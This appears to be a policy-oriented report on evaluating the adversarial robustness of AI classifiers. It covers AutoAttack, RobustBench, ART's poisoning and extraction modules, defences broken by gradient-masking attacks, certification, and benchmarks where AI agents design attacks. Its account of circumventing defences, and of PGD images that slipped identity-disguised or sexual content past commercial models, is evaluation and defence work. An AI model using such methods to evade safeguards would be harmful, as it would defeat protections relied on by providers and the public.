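With a limit of 5,000 queries per image, a test on 1,000 images could need up to five million queries. A company testing its own model needs only the computing time to run them. An outsider would have to pay for the queries and avoid drawing attention, so a model's failure in this test doesn't mean that an outsider could repeat the attack cheaply or unnoticed.

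Some systems, such as the bank's loan model, return only a yes or a no. The Boundary Attack can work from that answer alone. It starts with an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small random steps, discarding any step that makes the answer correct. The result is an input that the model still gets wrong and that is as close to the original as the attack could get.

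### Combining attacks and counting failures

Different attacks fool a model on different images. Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 images correctly, and attack A makes it misclassify 300 of those. That leaves 640, so robust accuracy against A is 64%. The tester then runs attack B on the remaining 640 and makes the model misclassify another 80. That leaves 560, so robust accuracy against both attacks is 56%.

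Robust accuracy has to be counted image by image, and an image passes only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Averaging the attacks' separate results can make the model look more robust just because a second attack was run. If B on its own breaks 250 of the 940 images, robust accuracy against B is 69%, and averaging that with the first attack's 64% gives 66.5%. With the image-by-image count, adding an attack can lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack on the same images with the same budget.

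AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, automates this procedure, so the tester chooses only the measure of change and the budget, ε. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists AutoAttack's four attacks as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square. The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so a tester can't weaken them by choosing a poor one. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and succeeds if that change is within ε.

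The two APGD attacks differ in the quantity they try to increase. APGD-CE uses the ordinary loss, which can fail when a model is extremely confident. Suppose a model's raw scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying all three by 100 does not change its answer, but the probability of the top class becomes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. APGD-DLR instead divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In this example the ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, both before and after the multiplication.

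This combination was much harsher than the tests researchers had run on their own defences. Talluri recounts that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than 10 points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) includes the log of a short run with two of the four attacks. The model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly, or 92%. APGD-CE fooled it on 19 of those 46, leaving 27 of the 50 correctly classified, or 54%. APGD-DLR then attacked the remaining 27 and fooled it on one more, leaving 26, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack on the same 50 images had left 58%.

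The same model's official robust accuracy is higher, at 59.53%, even though the official test uses all four attacks. The short run gave a lower figure because it used only 50 images, which leaves a margin of error of about 14 points either way. With the full 10,000 test images, the margin is about one point. The main reason to use fewer images is to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a test on a quarter of the images, because each adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network. Its figures were about half a point higher than the official ones.

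### The leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks published models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. According to its website, there are more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it is still unclear which methods work and which only appear to. Independent testing helps tell them apart. For example, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported 58% robust accuracy for a model they published in 2020, and AutoAttack reduced it to 53.42%.

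The organisers restrict entry so that a standard set of attacks can measure robustness reasonably accurately. In general, a model must have usable gradients, must give the same output every time for the same input, and must not run its own optimisation procedure while answering. Croce and colleagues explain that defences which break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The organisers also accept results from attacks designed against a particular model, and they publish the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. A company's product doesn't have to meet these entry conditions, so AutoAttack may be less reliable on it than on the models in the table.

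These were the leading models in mid-2026, with the undefended models that RobustBench lists for comparison. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Test set and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-94-16) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Undefended (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, ε = 0.5 | Leader (WideResNet-70-16) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
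| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | Leader (WideResNet-70-16) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | Leader (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | Undefended (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |

The names in brackets are network designs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs.

The CIFAR-10 leader under ℓ∞ comes from a 2024 paper by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranks it first in June 2026. The runner-up on RobustBench is a version of the same network with a modification called MeanSparse. RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, but Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives it 75.28% and calls it the most robust. RobustBench's policy of publishing the lowest known figure might explain the difference.

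Progress has been slow by the standards of machine learning. The best CIFAR-10 entry from 2020 has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, so the record rose by about eight points in four years and then stopped. The leading model still fails on more than a quarter of small photographs in ten easy categories, under changes a person would barely notice. If a standard required 90% robust accuracy at this budget, no model on the leaderboard would pass.

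### What robustness costs

The table compares different networks, so it doesn't show how much a defence reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the undefended model's, and on ImageNet it is two points higher. But the ImageNet leader is a large modern design, while the undefended ResNet-50 dates from 2015. RobustBench also lists a defended ResNet-50, with a clean accuracy of 64.02% and a robust accuracy of 34.96%. For that design, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points.

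Bunzel made this comparison for 184 of the 186 defended models in four of RobustBench's rankings. For each, he looked up the normal accuracy of an undefended model with the same design, or a similar design when he had no exact match. Under ℓ∞, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only two of the defended models were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain, because only 10 of the 38 matches were exact, and the average loss for those 10 was 14.0 points. Bunzel also compares the models with the best undefended model of any design, which widens the gap on CIFAR-10 to 12 points. That comparison is less useful for measuring how much accuracy a defence loses, since some of the difference comes from the better design.

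Most of the defended models get their robustness from adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model, then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly. The model learns to give the same answer for images within ε of the original, though it may still misclassify ones that PGD didn't find.

The linear classifier shows how this can reduce accuracy. An attacker can lower its score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so that sum has to be small for the classifier to be robust. Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 0.01, and the developer increases the 300 on the most informative values to 0.02 and sets the rest to zero. The largest possible shift in the score falls from 0.96 to about 0.19. But the classifier now ignores 2,772 values, many of which contained a little useful evidence, so it will make more mistakes on unaltered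 pictures. Something similar probably happens in neural networks, where faint patterns can be useful for classification but are easy for an attacker to reverse.

Developers can choose how to balance clean accuracy against robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the model ranked sixth by robust accuracy has a clean accuracy of 85.21% and a robust accuracy of 38.72%. Many companies would prefer it to the top-ranked model, which scores ten points lower on normal images and four points higher under attack.

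Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. For the two ResNet-50 models, more than 26% of all inputs would have to be attacks before the defended one made fewer mistakes overall. If a mistake caused by an attacker did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 3.5%. A bank might reasonably decide that a successful fraud is at least ten times as harmful as an ordinary error. But a hospital whose X-ray classifier lost 12.5 points of accuracy would misread 125 more images in every thousand, even if nobody attacked it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as resistance to attack, so a provider can't choose a model on robustness alone.

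Training a model against attacks can also make it worse at handling accidental damage to its inputs. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three defended ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog seems to be an unusually bad case, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage. Still, a provider that improved its results on attacks (Article 15, paragraph 5) could worsen its results on errors and faults (paragraph 4), and it would notice only if it tested both.

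### Inputs that aren't pictures

Adding a small number to every input makes sense for pixels but not for a loan application. An application might contain a job title, a postcode and a number of children, and its monthly repayment has to be consistent with the amount and length of the loan. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee et al., 2023) therefore describes the attacker's problem more generally, as finding a permitted transformation T such that F(T(x)) ≠ F(x), where F(x) is the model's answer for input x. For images, T usually adds δ. For other data, the tester has to list the permitted edits and the rules that the result must obey.

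Their toolkit, also from IBM, then treats the attack as a search. It starts from the original input, applies permitted edits, scores the results and continues from the most promising ones until it finds a sequence of edits that changes the model's answer. For a loan application, one edit might reword the purpose of the loan and another might extend its term, with the repayment recalculated each time. The quality of the test depends on the list of permitted edits, so someone who knows what applicants can actually change has to write it.

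Using image methods on such data can produce a poor defence as well as an unrealistic test. Eykholt and colleagues trained one model against image-style changes to its numerical inputs, though some of the altered inputs matched no real object. When they then attacked the model with realistic altered objects, the training had raised its accuracy from 19% to 29%, but it had also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 92% to 82%.

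A test without any search is weaker still. In a second experiment, Hummel and colleagues made preset changes to some spam messages, such as writing "netw0rk" for "network" and adding a polite closing phrase. None of the messages got past the filter. But the researchers didn't use the filter's responses to look for better changes, and they describe the exercise as a limited check on robustness, not an attack.

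### ART's other modules

ART's poisoning module produces altered training data, and the tester usually then has to train a model on it. To test for a backdoor, the tester supplies the original training data, a trigger such as a small sticker, the class that the trigger should produce and the share of the data to poison. Some attacks also need a substitute model that does a similar job. After training, the tester measures the model's accuracy on normal inputs and how often it assigns inputs with the trigger to the attacker's class.

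Armory, another testing toolkit, supports four poisoning scenarios, which its *Poisoning* guide describes. One is Witches' Brew, which the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also includes under the name "gradient matching". The attacker slightly changes some training images but not their labels, so that training on them pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on a mislabelled target would. By default, ART's version makes up to eight attempts and trains for up to 250 passes through the data, so the test could take a lot of computing for a large model. Running any of these attacks measures the damage that somebody could do after getting into the training data, but not how hard it is to get in.

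To test for extraction, the tester supplies the model, a set of inputs to send to it and, for the two attacks that make approximate copies, an untrained model to turn into the copy. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) returns the copy without a score, so the tester has to compare the two models on new inputs and record how often they agree and how many queries the copy needed. ART's default number of queries is one, so a tester who left it unchanged would almost certainly conclude that the model can't be copied.

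For membership inference, the tester needs records that were in the training data and records that weren't. In the main version of the attack, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) trains a second model to tell the two groups apart using the tested model's answers or losses. The tester then tries the second model on other records and compares the result with random guessing. A real attacker may not know any of the training records. ART can imitate this situation by training "shadow models", which stand in for the real model and are trained on data the attacker knows.

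An attribute inference test uses records with one detail hidden, and its result is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. Someone's salary, for example, may be easy to guess from their job and age without using the model under test. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox therefore includes a baseline attack that guesses the hidden detail from the other details alone. If the baseline is right 70% of the time and the attack on the model is right 72% of the time, the model reveals very little.

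ART also has metrics that don't involve running an attack. One of them, CLEVER, estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the model's answer. It divides the model's lead for its chosen class over a rival by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink near the input. For the linear classifier, the lead is 0.9 and the rate is the sum of the weights' sizes, 30.72, so the smallest change that flips the answer is 0.9/30.72, or about 7.5/255. The attack succeeded because this is just under the budget of 8/255.

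In a neural network, the rate varies from point to point. CLEVER measures it at many random points around the input and uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the maximum. According to the *art.metrics* documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), what the tester provides must include a model with gradients, a single input, the measure of change, the radius to search and the number of points to sample. If the sample misses a steep spot, the score will be too high, so it is an estimate, not a guarantee. For models made of decision trees, ART has a separate method that calculates a bound on robustness without random sampling.

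## Can a good toolkit score be trusted on its own terms?

A good toolkit score needs more support than a bad one, which is usually reliable. Suppose an attack makes a model misclassify 400 of 1,000 images without exceeding the allowed change to each image. Anyone can check those 400 altered images. For each of the other 600, either no small enough change exists or the attack was too weak to find one, and the score is the same in both cases.

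Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe this as an asymmetry, because one successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Checking every possible change would show whether any attack succeeds, but Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard in most practical cases, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. A measured robust accuracy of 60% therefore means that the true figure is 60% or lower, and how much lower depends largely on the kind of defence.

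### How a defence can hide the gradient

White-box attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if the model remains just as easy to fool. For example, Hummel and colleagues tried to defend their digit reader by rounding every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels.

Take the linear classifier from the previous section, with 3,072 input values, weights of size 0.01, a score of 0.9 for "cat" and an ε of 8/255. The 16 levels are 17/255 apart. A PGD attack on the whole system then goes as follows:

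1. PGD calculates how the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter.
2. The rounded pixel almost always stays the same, so the gradient is zero.
3. The size of the next step is α · sign(0), which is also zero, and the image doesn't move.
4. The toolkit records that the model withstood the attack.

A random starting point barely helps, because random noise of this size shifts the score by only a few hundredths.

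Now suppose the attacker ignores the rounding and moves every pixel by 8/255 in the harmful direction. On average, 8 out of 17 pixels cross a rounding threshold, and each of those jumps by 17/255. The average change after rounding is 8/17 × 17/255 = 8/255, the same as without the defence. The score still falls by about 0.96, and the answer still changes to "dog".

Real networks are more complicated, so Athalye and colleagues developed a more careful version called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. At each step, the attacker runs the real model, rounding included, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had returned its input unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough for the attack to work over many steps. Leaving the defence out both when running the model and when calculating the gradient worked much less well on some defences, and not at all on others.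 Hummel and colleagues tested rounding with that weaker kind of attack, so the 46.6% accuracy they measured is probably too high.

Athalye and colleagues also used their method to get past JPEG compression. An upload form that compresses every image would give the model behind it much less protection against an attacker who knew about the compression.

Randomness can hide the gradient too. One defence resized and padded each image at random, so a change that worked for one random draw could fail on the next. Its designers measured an accuracy of 32.8% under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell to zero. A third kind of defence processes the image so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. One example is PixelDefend, which tries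 to clean each image before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but an attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 9%.

Hiding the gradient can also weaken a defence that works. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 8/255, which would still be a record today. The better attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The encoding had probably weakened the attack used in training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

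### The record of broken defences

These examples come from a systematic check by Athalye and colleagues of nine defences accepted by a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the researchers circumvented six of those completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

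Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that hardly any papers did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. Many of the original testers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without working out how to adapt it to the new defence.

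One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how they change nearby. The designers combined this with adversarial training, ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, which seemed to find failures by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%. This took about two million gradient calculations per image, and nobody would choose such settings without first studying why the ordinary attack had failed.

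Another defence, a detector, added noise to each input and rejected the input if the model's scores changed in a suspicious way. Ordinary attacks tend to produce images that the model either barely misclassifies or misclassifies with unusual confidence, and the detector caught both. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked a normal image from another class and altered the attacked image until the model gave both images matching scores. They also did some averaging over the noise, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

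No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences. The mathematical tools were already well known, so the original testers could have found these failures themselves. In *yet another broken defense*, Nicholas Carlini, a member of the team, counts more than 30 published defences that he has broken, plus about a dozen unpublished ones.

Research on backdoors has some of the same problems. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers proposing backdoor defences. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. For more than 73% of the defences, the test data included MNIST or CIFAR-10, and none of the five most common test attacks was newer than 2021.

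They then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 of the defences. Several worked well on MNIST, but on ImageNet only one, Metasift, stopped nearly all the backdoors while keeping reasonable accuracy (roughly 66% to 80%). The rest either let the backdoors through or ruined the model. On CIFAR-100, against an attack that leaves every label correct, even Metasift blocked the backdoor only by reducing normal accuracy to single digits. A provider that had tested any of these defences on one dataset could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about another. Schwinn and colleagues warn that research on language models risks repeating this history.

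Specialists designed these defences, and most published enough for others to check their work. A company that tests its own recruitment software has less expertise, faces less outside scrutiny, and has a strong incentive to stop testing once the score looks good.

### The same attack in different libraries

Even without an unusual defence, a model may score better than it should because of how the attack was programmed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries, including ART, and from the attacks' original authors. It tested them on nine image classifiers, using default settings apart from a few adjustments, with a limit of 2,000 passes through the model per image.

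An attack's "optimality" is measured against the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each image. It is 100% if the attack matches that size on every image, and falls as the attack needs larger changes.

On CIFAR-10, the results for APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, varied widely between implementations. Under ℓ∞, the original code scored 97.5% and ART's version scored 77.5%. Under ℓ₁, which limits the sum of all the changes, the original scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%.

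A simplified example shows how optimality relates to robust accuracy, which is a separate measure. Suppose that a model classifies every image correctly, and that the smallest changes that fool it are spread evenly between 0 and 16/255. At an ε of 8/255, a perfect attack leaves half of the images correctly classified, so robust accuracy is 50%. Now suppose a weaker attack needs changes that are larger by the same factor on every image. The measured robust accuracy would be 51% if the attack's optimality were 97.5%, 61% if it were 77.5%, and 87% if it were 26%.

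The 26% figure is a little unfair to ART. By default, ART's APGD restarts from five random points, while the original starts from one. Restarting normally makes an attack stronger, but here it used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could try smaller changes. A company testing its own model has no such limit, and Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting an attacker's computation to a few thousand steps isn't meaningful anyway. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) later summarizes the same work and repeats the drop from 90.9% to 26% without mentioning that it applies only to ℓ₁.

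Code from outside ART can score poorly too. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD code scored only 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The two used different default losses. Two of the AttackBench researchers wrote AdvLib, so its defaults may suit their test well. The team also found programming errors that made some attacks crash.

Default settings can therefore decide whether a product passes. If a standard required 60% robust accuracy under APGD at 8/255, the model in the example would pass with a 77.5% implementation and fail with a 97.5% one. The description "APGD, ε = 8/255, default settings" would be accurate in both reports, and a provider that assessed its own system could pick the library that gave the better result.

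A standard could prevent this by specifying the library, version, loss, and number of steps and restarts. That would make results comparable. But it would also preserve any bug in that version until the standards committee updated the text, and developers could tune their models to the exact test. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues mention the AI Act as a reason attack quality matters, and caution against relying on ready-made implementations in regulatory settings without validating them first.

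### Noticing that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that make some bad tests easy to spot. A one-step attack shouldn't beat an attack with many steps, a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, and random guessing shouldn't find failures that a gradient attack misses. Accuracy should fall as ε grows, and reach zero when there is no limit on the change, because the attacker can then replace the image with a picture of something else.

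Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs before anyone broke it. Images altered to fool a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack. Hummel and colleagues' results for the digit reader look reliable, since PGD was at least as strong as FGSM at every budget and accuracy fell almost to zero at the largest budget. An inspector can make these comparisons without access to the model if the report includes more than one attack and more than one ε.

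Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the idea into six automatic checks for gradient-based attacks:

| What goes wrong | How the tester can tell | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | It is zero, or the calculation returns an error | Replace the part that hides it with an approximation |
| The gradient is too noisy | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random draws |
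| The software returns the wrong image | The attack fooled the model along the way, but its final image doesn't | Keep the best image found |
| The attack stops too early | The last 10 steps still bring at least 1% of the total improvement | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack targets a simplified copy | The image fools the copy but not the real model | Design an attack for the full defence |
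| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

The third problem affected the PGD attacks in ART, Foolbox, CleverHans and Torchattacks, which the researchers call the four most used Python libraries for this purpose. PGD can find an image that fools the model, take another step and end on one that doesn't. These versions returned the last image, so the tester would have counted a successful attack as a failure.

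A tester can correct the first four problems fairly mechanically, but Pintor and colleagues say the remedies for the last two are hard to automate. They also compare their checks with software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs without proving that none remain. A stronger attack may still succeed even if every check is clear. Still, asking providers to include these checks would take little effort and make it harder to submit a high score that depends on a broken attack.

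### Is AutoAttack good enough as a minimum?

AutoAttack avoids many of these problems because it doesn't depend on one loss, on gradients alone or on the tester's choice of step size. It also works well on adversarially trained models. If a company reported 90% robust accuracy from a weak attack of its own and AutoAttack then gave 5%, a regulator would have learned for very little money that the company's figure was far too high.

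It makes sense to treat AutoAttack as a minimum in this way, so that a model that fails has a real problem but one that passes still needs more testing. However, AutoAttack is a static test that runs the same attacks on every system. Many commercial products wouldn't meet RobustBench's entry conditions, because they round, compress or randomise their inputs. Pintor and colleagues also found that AutoAttack returns the original image when it can't fool a model. A tester who attacks a substitute model and then tries the results on the real one would therefore sometimes submit unaltered images and overestimate the real model's robustness.

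The public leaderboard lets outsiders challenge a model's score, which the software can't do. The leading CIFAR-10 model's score has been open to challenge since 2024. Public scrutiny isn't perfect, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that the claims for six models from a widely used benchmark might be unreliable. But a bank's fraud model may get the same score as the CIFAR-10 model in its only test, without any outsider having tried to lower it.

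### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within ε can alter the model's answer for a particular input. Certifying correctly classified inputs gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which complements the upper bound from attacks. If an attack leaves 60% of the test images correctly classified, and the tester can prove that 40% will stay correctly classified under any change within ε, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

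The smallest change that flips the linear classifier's answer can be calculated exactly. It is about 7.5/255, so the calculation already certifies the answer for any smaller ε.

Neural networks are harder to verify. One kind of formal verification calculates, layer by layer, the range of values each part of the network could take. Suppose two pixels, x and y, can each be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. One neuron outputs x − y if that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same with y − x. Each output is between 0 and 0.2, so the method calculates a range of 0 to 0.4 for their sum. But the two outputs can't both be positive, so the sum never exceeds 0.2. If the model's answer changes when the sum reaches 0.3, the method can't certify the input even though it is safe. These errors build up over many layers.

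An exact method would consider each neuron's "on" and "off" states separately, which means about 10¹⁵ combinations for only 50 undecided neurons. Verification software can rule out many of these quickly, but Schwinn and colleagues say that most forms of certification have either failed to scale to large datasets or required a lot of extra computing. They also describe a significant gap between the bounds from certificates and those from attacks.

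Randomised smoothing works on larger networks. The provider adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and uses the majority answer. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the majority answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ₂ size below

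R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. With p = 0.99, it is about 1.16.

This is a real guarantee, but proving it for a larger R takes more computation. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ₂ size of up to 1.74. To cover all of these with σ = 0.5, the provider would have to show that p is at least 99.975%. Showing that with 99.9% confidence would take about 27,000 noisy copies of a single image, all classified the same way. The noise would also be very strong, at half the full brightness range, which makes the images harder to classify.

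Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ₂ changes below 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by about a third of one brightness level. RobustBench's ImageNet test, with an ε of 4/255 under ℓ∞, allows changes about twelve times as large in ℓ₂ terms. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so the provider would have to put that version on the market and run it many times for every customer.

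A certificate covers only changes of the stated kind and size, and attackers can make other changes. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists the Shadow Attack, by Amin Ghiasi and colleagues, as an attack that breaks certified defences. Its changes are larger than the certificate covers but smooth enough to escape notice, so the mathematics behind the certificate still holds. The attack can even produce a wrong answer with its own certificate, because a certificate proves only that an answer is stable, which doesn't make it correct.

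ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, but it leaves the provider to decide which property to prove and for what range of inputs. A regulator could reasonably ask for certificates for small models or for a few critical inputs, but not for every large image or language model, because current methods can't produce those certificates at useful values of ε.

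### Can AI agents design the adaptive attacks?

If proofs are impractical, the alternative is to design an adaptive attack for each product. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues said this work couldn't be automated. Five years later, Carlini and Tramèr helped build a benchmark that measures how well AI agents design such attacks.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* by narrowing 612,495 research papers down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences for image classifiers and had published their code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. An AI agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit, ε, on how much it may alter each image. It breaks the defence if the defence's accuracy on the altered images falls below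 half its normal level.

Their agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real defences in the March 2025 version, it got 31 of the 51 running in a usable form, so it failed on the other 20 before the attack had properly begun. It obtained a gradient for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11, or about 21%, with a full attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of TensorFlow, largely because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix.

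The results improved within months. In the conference version, published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the simplified ones, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. A company that tested an agent only on simplified defences would therefore greatly overestimate its ability to break real ones.

These scores are for models that are now well out of date, and current agents would probably do considerably better. *Claudini* (2026) offers related evidence for this. It gave agents a library of existing attacks on language models and let them propose, program and test new ones without human help. The agents' attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents were inventing general attacks rather than breaking one particular defence, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do on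 AutoAdvExBench. Toolkits could still add attacks like these to their standard sets.

For testers, the price could matter as much as the success rate. In the March 2025 version, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At the higher price, 100 attempts would cost $374. A small company that could not hire a specialist could then afford an adaptive test of every new version of its product. It would be hard to argue that such a test was "not reasonably attainable", which is the exception in the draft European standard.

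The result would still be only an upper bound on robustness. An agent that fails may have misread the code or used the wrong version of a library, as the 2025 agents often did. A useful report would have to name the model, the budget, the number of attempts and the stage at which each attempt failed. Agents also improve quickly, so a clean result from one year might be worth little the next. The provider would have to repeat the test even if its product hadn't changed.

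Attackers can use the same agents, but they usually lack the defence's source code, which the benchmark supplies and a provider already has. A provider that runs the test could therefore find weaknesses first, though this helps only if it can repair them. The provider loses this advantage if the product relies on published code or if somebody steals a copy of the model.

Some attackers don't need an agent. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose ordinary PGD, a technique that had been public for years. They used it on publicly available image models to alter pictures, then showed the pictures to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to those systems' parameters. In tests that disguised people's identities or hid sexual content, the attacks succeeded between 22% and 100% of the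 time.

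## Which attacks on deployed systems do the toolkits leave out?

The toolkits leave out most of the methods people are known to have used against deployed AI systems. In a typical toolkit test, the attacker makes a tiny change to a digital input, sends it straight to the model and tries again as often as necessary. In recorded attacks, people have instead misspelled words, cropped images and fed pictures to an app without using its camera. A model that passes the toolkit's tests may therefore still be easy to beat.

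### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

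Apruzzese and colleagues asked a cybersecurity company for data from a working phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate a real company's site. In slides for a 2023 conference, they report that in July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the rest and found decades-old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

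This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages that left the detector unsure. A gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong, as with the panda, and the sample would have excluded such a page. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

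The second case is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The Square Attack may use 5,000 queries on one image, although that is a different task. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the winners seem to have taken more time. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, a measure that would not include this extra time.

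The third case is Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on sending many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't get immediate feedback. Testing only the deep-learning model with ART would miss both the protection and the weaknesses of the earlier layers.

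Research papers rarely cover any of this. Apruzzese and colleagues checked 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning. Of those, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's own time.

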